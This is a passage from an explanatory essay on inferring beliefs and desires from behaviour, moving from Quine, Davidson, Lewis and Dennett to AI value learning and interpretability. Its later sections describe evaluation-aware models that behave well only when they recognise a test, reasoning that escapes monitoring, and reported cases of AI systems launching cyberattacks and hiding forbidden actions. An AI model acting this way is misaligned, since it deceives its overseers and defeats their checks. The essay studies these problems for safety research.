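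The observer can't test the man's beliefs without assuming something about what he wants. Suppose the observer offers him €10 if it rains or €10 if a coin lands heads. Picking the coin suggests that he thinks rain is less likely than not, but only if he wants the money, thinks the coin is fair and expects the observer to pay. Testing what he wants likewise requires assuming something about his beliefs. Asking him adds a third unknown, which is what he means by his words. If he says "It's going to be lovely today", the observer learns little without knowing what he means by "lovely".

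The American philosopher Donald Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for working out what someone believes, wants and means, all together and from scratch. In *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), he argues that something counts as evidence about any one of these only if the interpreter makes untested assumptions about the other two.

### Quine's rabbit

Davidson took the problem from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had asked only about language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine imagined a translator who faces a completely unknown language and can observe only what its speakers do and what happens around them. In Quine's best-known example, a speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who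 points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The translator could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "the same", and could translate it to fit either reading.

Quine also claimed that, for whole sentences, two translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations. As Bostrom explains in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, the thesis is that there is no fact about which manual is right, not just that we lack the evidence to tell. For Quine, the only facts that could make a translation correct are facts about how people are disposed to speak, and both manuals fit all of those.

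So for Quine, when two manuals both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, there is no fact about which is right. His argument still rules out most possible manuals, because they would not fit what speakers say. But his conclusion depends on the premise that only dispositions to speak determine what a speaker means. Someone who thinks the speaker's brain also helps determine this can accept that both manuals fit his behaviour and still hold that one is wrong.

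### Davidson and the principle of charity

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, shows that we interpret people's words by assuming that most of their beliefs are reasonable. His example uses ketches and yawls, two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the mast is. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

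If a speaker of an unknown language accepts a certain sentence only when it is raining nearby, an interpreter's best first guess is that it means "it is raining". The sentence could instead mean "it is sunny", with the speaker wrong every time, but an interpreter who took such possibilities seriously could never begin. This is the reason for the principle of charity, the idea that we have to count people right in most matters if we want to understand them. People can still be wrong or disagree with us, but without a background of agreement we couldn't tell what they were wrong about.

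*Expressing Evaluations* extends the principle to desires. Davidson starts from facts about which of two sentences a person would rather have true, before the interpreter knows what either sentence means. A theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey then makes it possible to extract beliefs from these preferences. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence S measures how welcome it would be to learn that S is true, and learning something already certain counts as 0. It follows that

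P(S) × D(S) + P(not S) × D(not S) = 0

where P is how probable the person thinks something is and D is its desirability. In Davidson's example, someone finds it equally desirable that there is no nuclear war tomorrow and that he finds a quarter in the street. Let both have a desirability of 1, and suppose he gives the first a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. The desirability of a war is then −99, and that of finding no quarter is about −0.01. An interpreter who sees that he dreads the falsity of the first sentence much more than the falsity of the second can conclude that he thinks the first more likely to be true.

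A pattern of preferences can reveal this much only if it is roughly rational. The interpreter also has to work out what the sentences mean, which requires assuming that the speaker mostly believes and wants what other people would in the same surroundings. Davidson calls this "the only policy available if we want to understand other people".

Davidson thought the remaining ambiguity was harmless. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) quotes Davidson's comparison with temperature, which we can report as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius without disagreeing about anything. On this view, two successful interpretations of the umbrella man would describe the same facts in different notations, so having to choose between them would not mean that we were ignorant of a fact or that one was missing. But Davidson also held that the less rational someone is, the less precisely anyone can say what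 they believe or want.

### Lewis and the man whose every atom is known

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis gives the interpreter much more information. He supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the charge on each particle in his brain, but nothing about his mind. He asks how, and how far, the physical facts determine what Karl wants, not how anyone could find that out in practice.

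Lewis proposed six principles that a correct interpretation must more or less satisfy. In the table, Karl is the man without the umbrella, and in his language "Ionlay!" may mean that a lion is present.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his life so far | Having seen a clear sky, he expects sun |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | He leaves the umbrella because he expects to stay dry without it |
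| Truthfulness | He tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same | He avoids shouting "Ionlay!" when there is no lion |
| Generativity | Fairly simple rules give the meanings of all his sentences | "Ionlay" contributes the same meaning to many sentences |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | If he sees a lion and has no reason to hide it, he will say so |
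| Triangle | His attitudes are the same in his language and in ours | If he believes "Ionlay!", he believes that a lion is present |

One worry is that interpreters have to rely on their own opinion of what Karl ought to believe and want. Lewis replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But he wanted us to take Karl's history into account, rather than simply credit him with our own views. If Karl grew up in a desert where people run outside to greet the rain, a charitable interpreter should seriously consider that he may like getting wet.

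Lewis accepted that there is sometimes no fact to find, in two kinds of case. The first comes from Quine, whose examples had shown that what whole sentences mean doesn't settle what each word refers to. In the second, no interpretation satisfies every principle, and several compromises are equally good. Lewis's example is the "confused desires of a compulsive thief". Suppose the thief steals things he has no use for and hates himself afterwards. Rationalization favours saying that he wants to steal, since that gives him a reason for what he does, while charity favours saying that he wants to stop. The nurse who scrolls until half past one while wishing she were asleep may be a mild case of this. If so, there is no precise fact about how much she wants the next clip for the app to learn.

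Lewis refused to accept that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that two could satisfy all the principles found so far, he would conclude that some principles were still missing. He openly presented this position as a creed, and no example could refute it.

In his 1983 postscripts to the paper, Lewis adds that what Karl wants depends partly on other people. We say that a state of a defective pocket calculator's circuits stores a certain number because the same state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in a state that amounts to wanting fame in most people. If several ways of interpreting people in general tie for best but disagree about what Karl wants, his desires are indeterminate to that extent. One option is then to credit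 him only with the desires on which they all agree. An assistant follows the same policy if it keeps cake away from the dieter because every remaining explanation supports doing so.

### What charity rules out

These principles serve as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. Rationalization rules out the idea that the dieter always chooses what she least wants, because her desires would then give her reasons against everything she did. It also counts against the idea that she wants nothing, because she would then have no particular reason to take the cake. But it allows the idea that she wants exactly whatever she does, because if she gets a reward for each movement simply because she makes it, she always has an excellent reason to make it. Only charity rules this out, since nobody in her place would want, for its own sake, to reach for a plate at 8.14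 with her left hand.

Armstrong treats such principles as assumptions that we have to add to the evidence, whereas Davidson and Lewis see them as part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean. Lewis compares them to the principles of a scientific theory that introduces new terms. On this view, something counts as a desire only if it more or less behaves as the theory says. If that is right, we don't need evidence to rule out that the dieter secretly wants the opposite of everything she pursues, because a state that worked in reverse like that would not be a desire.

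This answers the sceptic better than the engineer, who still has to write the principles into a program. Assuming that people are "mostly reasonable" rules out absurd explanations of their behaviour but leaves many others possible. For example, the dieter's slice of cake could have been a lapse or a treat, since reasonable people have both.

### Dennett and two accounts of Ella

If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck by assuming that they see it and don't want to be hit. Predicting this by starting from the light entering their eyes and calculating what every nerve will do would be hopeless. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls the easy method the *intentional stance*. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

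The American philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires just means behaving in ways this method predicts reliably and in detail. On this view, whether the umbrella man expects sun is an objective matter, because attributing that belief to him can fail to predict what he does. But he can expect sun without having anything in his head that resembles the sentence "It will be sunny". Dennett applies the method even to clams and thermostats, which many readers have found too generous.

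*Real Patterns* draws a stronger conclusion about ambiguity. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things, and both predict her behaviour well, but they go wrong in different places. They make the same prediction in ninety of a hundred cases, and each is right in five of the other ten. Neither man can find a pattern in his failures that would help him improve his account, so each treats them as noise.

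Brown and Jones may disagree about something as momentous as whether Ella will decide to kill herself, with Brown predicting that she will and Jones that she won't. If she does kill herself, Dennett says, this doesn't necessarily show that Brown understood her better, because Jones's other predictions may have been right as often as Brown's. Dennett thinks her behaviour can contain two different and equally real patterns, with no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs. Davidson's comparison with thermometers is therefore a poor one, since switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes what weather we predict.

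It seems hard to believe that Ella's intention to die could depend on who is interpreting her. Dennett accepts that evidence from her brain, in the last seconds before she acted, would have supported Brown's account. But reading her brain would mean abandoning the intentional stance for a far more detailed method that neither man was using. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that beliefs are patterns in behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are structures in the brain, could say that at most one of the two accounts is correct and that we don't know which. Dennett claims only to have shown that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence, not that it is false.

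Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella can also predict different behaviour, unlike the rival explanations of the dieter, which always predict the same behaviour. Anyone responsible for Ella's safety has good reason to care about this difference and should take Brown's warning seriously, whichever account gives her "real" beliefs.

### Preferences that begin with the question

Dennett argues that language often forces people to state desires more specific than any they had. In his invented example, a customer asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. If the customer answers "forty", he may then feel some commitment to that number.

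Psychologists have evidence that something similar happens with real preferences. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Later the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

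Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Random slips can't explain these reversals, because reversals in the other direction were much less common. The usual explanation is that people think mainly about the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it, even with real money at stake.

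This pattern can cost a person money. Suppose a student prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $7. A trader could sell her the riskier bet for $7, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4, leaving her with neither bet and $3 poorer.

An observer who saw only her choices would conclude that she prefers the safer bet, while one who saw only the prices she put on the bets would conclude that she prefers the riskier one. Perhaps she has a real preference that one of the two questions distorts. Many psychologists conclude instead that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the way they are asked helps determine what it is. If that happened here, she had no earlier preference between the bets for either observer to miss.

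Many preferences seem sturdier than this. The students were comparing unfamiliar bets of nearly equal value, and few people would reverse themselves between winning $5 and winning $500. People's survey answers are also fairly stable over several weeks, but researchers measured this by asking the same questions twice. A student could choose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one every month for a year, and each answer would look stable. Getting the same answer from different ways of asking is better evidence that a preference exists independently of the question.

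Experience may also make preferences more consistent. In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people in roughly the way described above, and most of the reversals disappeared after a few losses. The participants might have discovered what they preferred all along, or they might equally have settled on one answer to avoid losing more money.

### Are preferences too thin?

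Suppose a woman has to choose between taking a job abroad that she has hoped for since she was a student and staying near her elderly mother. If she stays, an observer can record that she ranked staying above leaving, but the record doesn't show whether she stayed out of love, duty or fear of her brother's reaction.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are for this reason a poor representation of what people value. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses the reasons and values behind them. Many of these values are what philosophers call *thick* concepts, such as loyalty or cruelty, which both describe and evaluate an action. Someone who understands that the woman stayed out of loyalty can guess much better what she would do if her mother moved in with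 her brother, or if a friend fell ill, than someone who knows only that she stayed.

Their second objection is that people can't always put their values on one scale. The woman may be unable to rank the two options, yet not regard them as equally good. If she did, an extra €100 a year for the job should make her prefer it, and it plainly doesn't. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

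One of the alternatives that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list, giving each option a range of numbers, would handle her case. If the job is worth between 40 and 70 and staying is worth between 50 and 60, the ranges overlap and she has no preference. Adding 1 to the job's range still leaves an overlap, but adding 30 puts the whole range above 60, so the job is clearly better.

Defenders of preferences have a good answer to much of this. A person can have preferences about anything, including whether she is loyal to her mother, so preferences can cover such values. If an observer knew how she would choose in every situation, including those where her mother moves or her brother changes his mind, the observer could infer most of her reasons. Using ranges of numbers is a modest change that keeps preferences at the centre. She still has to go or stay, so any assistant that acts for her needs some way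 to compare the two.

This answer is a better defence of what preferences could represent than of what anyone could learn from them. Nobody observes her choices in every situation, and to predict the unobserved ones, an observer has to understand something of what she counts as loyal. Having to act also doesn't show that she had a preference beforehand. She may choose by deciding what sort of daughter to be, and an observer who then reports that she preferred staying all along would be describing a preference that her decision created.

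Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learning reward functions suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, as the commuter does when she weighs a €3 toll against ten minutes. For an assistant with a broader role, they propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for what a good assistant does. A good human adviser would probably ask the woman what each option would mean to her and leave her to decide, rather than tell her which one she already prefers.

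## Do the same limits hold for AI systems, as observers and as the observed?

An AI system advising the woman about the job abroad has never had a mother or missed a flight home. A human adviser who has experienced both might understand her better, but would face some of the same limits.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to every observer, because it concerns only how behaviour relates to its possible explanations. A larger model with more data would predict the dieter's behaviour more accurately, but that behaviour alone still wouldn't show whether she wanted the cake. People interpret such behaviour using shared assumptions about what counts as a want or a mistake. A machine would need to acquire those assumptions, and it might start with the wrong ones.

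### An alien who studies people

Armstrong has imagined how that could happen. A highly intelligent alien notices that people talk differently in public and in private, and when upset and when calm. Members of her own species are most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes people are too. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise their bosses in public and mock them in private. Since they go on obeying their bosses, the praise seems to fit their behaviour better. She concludes that the mockery is a kind of social ritual.

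It would be very hard to correct her. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains the mistake, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. If people make the same point in passionate public speeches, she notices that the speeches sound strange and were planned in private, so she adds a rule that staged emotion is not sincere. The rule is true, but it gives her a reason to dismiss further corrections.

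She might correctly predict every compliment and every joke about the boss despite her mistake. It might show only when she tries to help, for example by arranging for employees to spend their weekends with the boss they seem to admire.

She could run tests, as psychologists do. She might pick something that people have a motive to lie about and that she can check, such as whether they finished a piece of work, and see whether they tell the truth more often in public or in private. But she can't check what people want in the same way, so she would have to assume that they are honest about their wants in the same circumstances in which they are honest about their work.

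Armstrong allows that the alien might learn to read people with a few correct assumptions and a great deal of observation. But the story is a warning that she might need more assumptions than anyone expects, and an AI that learned about people only by watching them could be in the same position.

Knowing every particle in someone's brain might not be enough either. One reader objected that people know their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of a brain must contain them somewhere. Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation of a system, and that you can't single out one interpretation from data about the system, however much you have. If the alien ran the simulation, the simulated person would praise the boss in public and mock him in private, just as the real person does. Armstrong thinks brain data would still reduce the number of assumptions the alien needs, if someone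 who already understands people could show her which region registers pleasure and which retrieves memories.

Lewis agreed that physical facts are not enough without principles such as charity, but he thought those principles were part of what "wanting" means. On that view, an alien who interpreted people by very different principles would not be describing their wants.

### Feelings a machine may never have had

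An AI system's lack of a human life matters most if people understand one another by simulation. Sally can use her own worries about money to predict Tom's, but a system that has never worried about money can't. If people rely on a theory instead, the system is at less of a disadvantage, because it can learn rules about money and worry without having either.

Neither account fully fits language models. A base model that continues a worried person's diary reproduces what such people write, which resembles simulation, but it may do so without any worry of its own. Models can also project their own knowledge and reasoning ability onto the people they simulate, even though they haven't lived a human life. Models that play students tend to know too much, and digital twins reason better than the people they represent.

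Predicting a feeling is also different from knowing what it is like. A doctor who has never had a migraine can know how long one usually lasts, that bright light will make it worse and that the patient will want to lie down. She may predict all this better than a patient having his first attack, but only he knows what a migraine feels like. An AI system might be in the doctor's position with every feeling.

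For many purposes the doctor's knowledge is enough. An assistant that dims the screen at the right moment has helped, whether or not it knows what a headache is like. Knowing what an experience is like matters more when someone has to compare two bad ones, such as a migraine and the side effects of a drug that prevents it. Even then, the doctor can ask people who have had both, and an AI system can read what they wrote.

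### Learning from what people write

Human writing gives language models a great advantage over the alien. Novelists explain that a man slammed the door because he was furious, diarists confess to things they wish they hadn't done, and advice columnists tell readers that they don't really want their former partners back. Models trained on such writing therefore get descriptions of behaviour together with people's judgements about it. Armstrong's optimistic scenario requires a few labelled examples of biases, and ordinary writing contains a vast number of rough labels.

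Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. A model that learns to predict text learns when people write "she didn't really want it", whether or not the statement is true. Anyone who relies on the model's judgement of the dieter is assuming that people are mostly right about what someone really wants.

One objection is that the model learns only what people say about minds, which is often wrong. For example, Eyal and colleagues found that taking someone's perspective did not reliably help people predict that person, though many people expect it to. A model that learned the popular view would give bad advice to couples. People also misdescribe their own motives, and they write more about quarrels than about quiet evenings.

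How much this matters depends on the question. Experiments can show that popular opinion is wrong about how well couples read each other. It is harder to see how everyone could be wrong to call anchoring a mistake rather than a preference. If Davidson and Lewis are right, the way people use words like "want" and "mistake" helps determine what those words mean, so a model that has learned this usage has learned much of what can't be learned from behaviour alone. Writing is less useful where people disagree. Even a model trained on every opinion about duty to one's parents couldn't predict from those opinions alone which one the woman with the job offer would accept.

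### Barnett and the genie

If language models have absorbed these assumptions, some older worries about AI may need revising. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, illustrated one with a genie. You wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. You did not say you wanted her alive and unhurt, and a complete list of such conditions would be very long.

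In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. The essay distinguishes *understanding* human values, which is knowing what people consider good and bad, from *caring* about them, which is acting to promote them. It distinguishes both from *value identification*, the task of producing a function that people can inspect and use to find the value of any outcome. Understanding doesn't guarantee value identification, because a system could know what people value and lie about it or say nothing.

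Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers expected value identification to be hard, and that GPT-4 made it look easier. Anyone could ask the model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. A later model's answers might then serve as the function that scores how good outcomes are. Barnett accepts that the researchers also expected advanced AI to understand human values, and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

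Barnett summarises MIRI's reply, in what he calls a rough caricature, as saying that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. He responds by citing earlier statements from MIRI, such as Nate Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

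Barnett seems right that this was good news. But a function that is good enough to answer questions may not be good enough to maximise. Meta's reward model, for example, strongly favoured a version of its chatbot that engaged users less. A more powerful system would search through far stranger outcomes for the ones with the highest scores, and some would score highly only because of errors in the function. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's story requires only the judgements you would make yourself. But people form their judgements mostly on ordinary outcomes, and nobody knows how reliable those judgements would be for the outcomes such a search would find.

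GPT-4 also succeeded mainly with values that most people share. Almost everyone wants their mother to leave the building unhurt. Learning where one person differs from the rest is much harder, as digital twins have shown.

The distinction between understanding and caring has remained relevant since 2023. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such models can explain why people object to this behaviour.

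### Popcorn in a transparent bag

Researchers often measure a model's grasp of other minds with false-belief tests like the one about Vicki's violin. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three studies that found mixed results for GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. In another, it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. In the third, it solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds.

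A high score may also reflect familiarity with the stories. In one classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often still answered that she thought the bag contained chocolate.

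Newer models do much better than GPT-3.5 on tests of this kind, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in October, reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that small changes to a test can still upset their answers. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds. The models performed very unevenly and still found some kinds of question difficult.

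Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to predict from these numbers something such as what a character believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes could predict both what was true in the story and what the character believed. When the researchers shifted the activations in the directions the probes had found, the models' performance on the tests changed. This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy because it shows that those directions affect what the models write.

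The review also describes evidence that these representations of belief improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. But rewording the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter can shift a model's representation of what someone else believes, while its representation of what is true stays fairly stable. So models seem to represent other people's beliefs, but not very reliably.

These tests cover only part of what an assistant needs. A false-belief story has a correct answer that its writer built in. The tests don't measure whether an assistant can tell if a real person's second slice of cake was a lapse or a treat.

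### Does a chatbot have a picture of its user?

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to study what a model infers about its user. They predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time, which they took as evidence that the model represents its user internally.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on this. It tested a program that had no language model and only counted short sequences of words and letters. Using only the users' messages, this program was right 91 to 98% of the time. The best probes closed 27% of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy for gender, 14% for socioeconomic status and 11% for age, and did worse than the program on education. If a user writes "my grandchildren", a probe can find traces of that phrase in the activations whether or not the model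 has drawn any conclusion about the user's age.

This doesn't show that the model lacks a picture of its user. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Changing the model's activations and watching what it writes would also be informative, as it was in the false-belief experiment.

Recommenders have a similar problem. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a language model that receives a written profile of each reader. The profiles formed clear groups in the model's activations, and editing a profile moved it smoothly in a consistent direction. But among 1,500 readers, the groups matched the readers' most-reviewed genres no better than chance. A probe identified the genre correctly for 45% of readers, while always guessing romance would have been right for 53%. The groups reflected how the profiles were worded, which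 revealed almost nothing about what the readers read.

Tracing how a model produces a particular word may reveal more than a probe can. In one example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions going to the gym to lift heavy weights, then asks for the fact box from an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model has to fill in entries such as gender, occupation and religion, and the researchers trace each answer to the neurons that contributed to it. They call this set-up relatively contrived. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot might never state its guess about a user's gender, but the guess could still affect its advice.

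### Predicting an AI from its behaviour

People trying to infer an AI system's aims from its behaviour face the same problem as the system does when it tries to infer theirs. A chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary might be avoiding harm to the victim, seeking its developers' approval, or reproducing a pattern without either aim. An aim here means only something that explains and predicts what a system does. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than it is for Tom. An AI doesn't have a brain like Sally's, and its descriptions of feelings are weak evidence because it learned to write them from people who have feelings.

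Inverse reinforcement learning works on language models too. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, compared models with versions trained to be less toxic. They gave both versions the same prompts, then looked for a reward function that scored the trained version's answers higher:

R(o) = θ · h(o)

Here h(o) is a list of numbers that represents the answer o, and θ is a list of weights, one for each number. Many different lists of weights fit the same answers. To narrow the choice, the method finds pairs of answers that the current weights score wrongly or almost equally, and requires a larger gap between their scores. When Patel and colleagues trained a new model on the inferred rewards, its toxicity fell nearly as much as with the true rewards.

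Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra requirements always leave fewer reward functions, but the requirements can exclude one function and still allow another that ranks all answers identically, such as the same function with every reward multiplied by ten. The researchers could check their result because they knew what the models had learned to avoid. With an unfamiliar AI, nobody would have the true rewards to check against.

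Even an observer who knows exactly what an AI is trying to achieve may be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI acts as if it has a model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of its choices where it was trained. They also assume that the AI always picks the option it expects to do best, and that the observer knows how it measures success. The observer is then uncertain only about what the AI believes will happen in new situations.

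Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Two in every five patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of those two, and B cures both. Among the three with poor blood pressure, each treatment cures one. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nothing changes for the two patients who already had good blood pressure. The other three may differ from them in hidden ways, such as fitness, so they may respond differently to the treatments even with the same blood pressure. At least two models of the world fit everything the AI and the observer have seen.

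| Patients cured, out of five | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new drug | 2 | 3 |
| With the new drug, according to one model | 1 | 4 |
| With the new drug, according to the other | 4 | 2 |

An AI will choose B if it has one of these models and A if it has the other, but its past behaviour can't show which one it has.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the observer can rule out A if B's worst possible result is better than A's best:

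P(cured, good pressure | B) > P(cured, good pressure | A) + P(poor pressure)

The probabilities describe patients before the new drug. B is sure to cure the 40% who already had good blood pressure. A might cure 80% of patients, made up of half of that group and all of the 60% who had poor blood pressure, so the observer can't rule out A. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well on them as before. B would then cure at least 90% of patients and A at most 55% (half of the 90% and all of the other 10%), so the AI would certainly choose B. The AI's behaviour is easier to predict when the new situation resembles one it has often met.

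Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. An observer also can't tell from behaviour whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group, because behaviour doesn't constrain the AI's beliefs about such imaginary cases.

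The most important assumption is that the observer knows the AI's goal. In the example, B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If the AI's beliefs about its training may be slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI is pursuing a substitute that accompanies recovery at least 90% of the time, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, the same as it would be without watching the AI.

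### When a system recognises a test

Developers can run a copy of the medical AI on simulated patients who take the new drug, see which treatment it picks, then reset it and try again, which nobody can do with a person. These tests would answer the question, provided that the AI behaves the same way in them as in hospitals.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines *evaluation-aware* systems, whose behaviour depends on something correlated with being tested, such as unusually tidy prompts. Such a system need not be planning to deceive. It may have learned habits that work on test-like prompts and fail elsewhere.

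A system that always follows its developer's rules and one that follows them only when it recognises a test will produce the same results with the same probabilities if the second recognises every test. A developer who starts out thinking the first kind is nine times as likely as the second should still think so after a thousand perfect scores. Santos-Grueiro proves that good behaviour in such tests can only narrow the possibilities to a set of systems that would all pass, some of which may behave badly after release.

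To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow a rule when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. The model always followed the rule in that case, but not reliably when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because this behaviour was trained deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself.

The tests become informative again if the system sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose it fails to recognise one test in a hundred and breaks the rules in a tenth of those. It will then fail one test in a thousand on average, and its chance of passing a thousand in a row is 37%. A thousand passes should therefore raise the developer's odds only from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

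This problem is less fundamental than the dieter problem, in which the rival explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. The two systems here behave differently after release, so people will eventually find out which one they have, but they may find out too late.

Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a widely used model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that it scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The 0% score was clearly misleading, but 8% is only an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test, because subtracting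 the pattern may have affected it in other ways.

### What access to internals adds

Developers can also read what a model writes as it reasons towards an answer, which is like asking Tom what he is thinking. This written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

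Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain completely how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts people can understand. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations directly and investigating why models have misbehaved. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and several accounts of its thinking may fit the same action.

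One tool for this translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The descriptions mention details such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies them. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also showed cases in which the model had recognised a test but its output didn't mention it.

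These translations raise Quine's problem in a new form. The reward depends only on whether the second copy can reconstruct the activations, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "angry" stands for "hungry". Such a code is less likely because both copies start out as ordinary language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt. Agreement between methods is good evidence, but someone still has to judge that an activation pattern means "this is a test", much as someone reading a poker program's code has to trust a variable's name.

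Researchers can check such judgements by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking others to find it. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25* describes an exercise in which several teams tried this, and the team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and analysing features of the model's activations worked best. Another promising technique was to have the model play other characters who knew about the aim but weren't inclined to hide it. This didn't require access to the model's internals.

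Real aims may be harder to find than planted ones. The researchers in that exercise had put the aim into the model through a particular set of documents, so there was a clear cause to find, but an aim that emerges from ordinary training may have no single source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated investigators given their translations could sometimes identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, even without its training data. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations directly is becoming more urgent, because developers may learn less and less from what models write.
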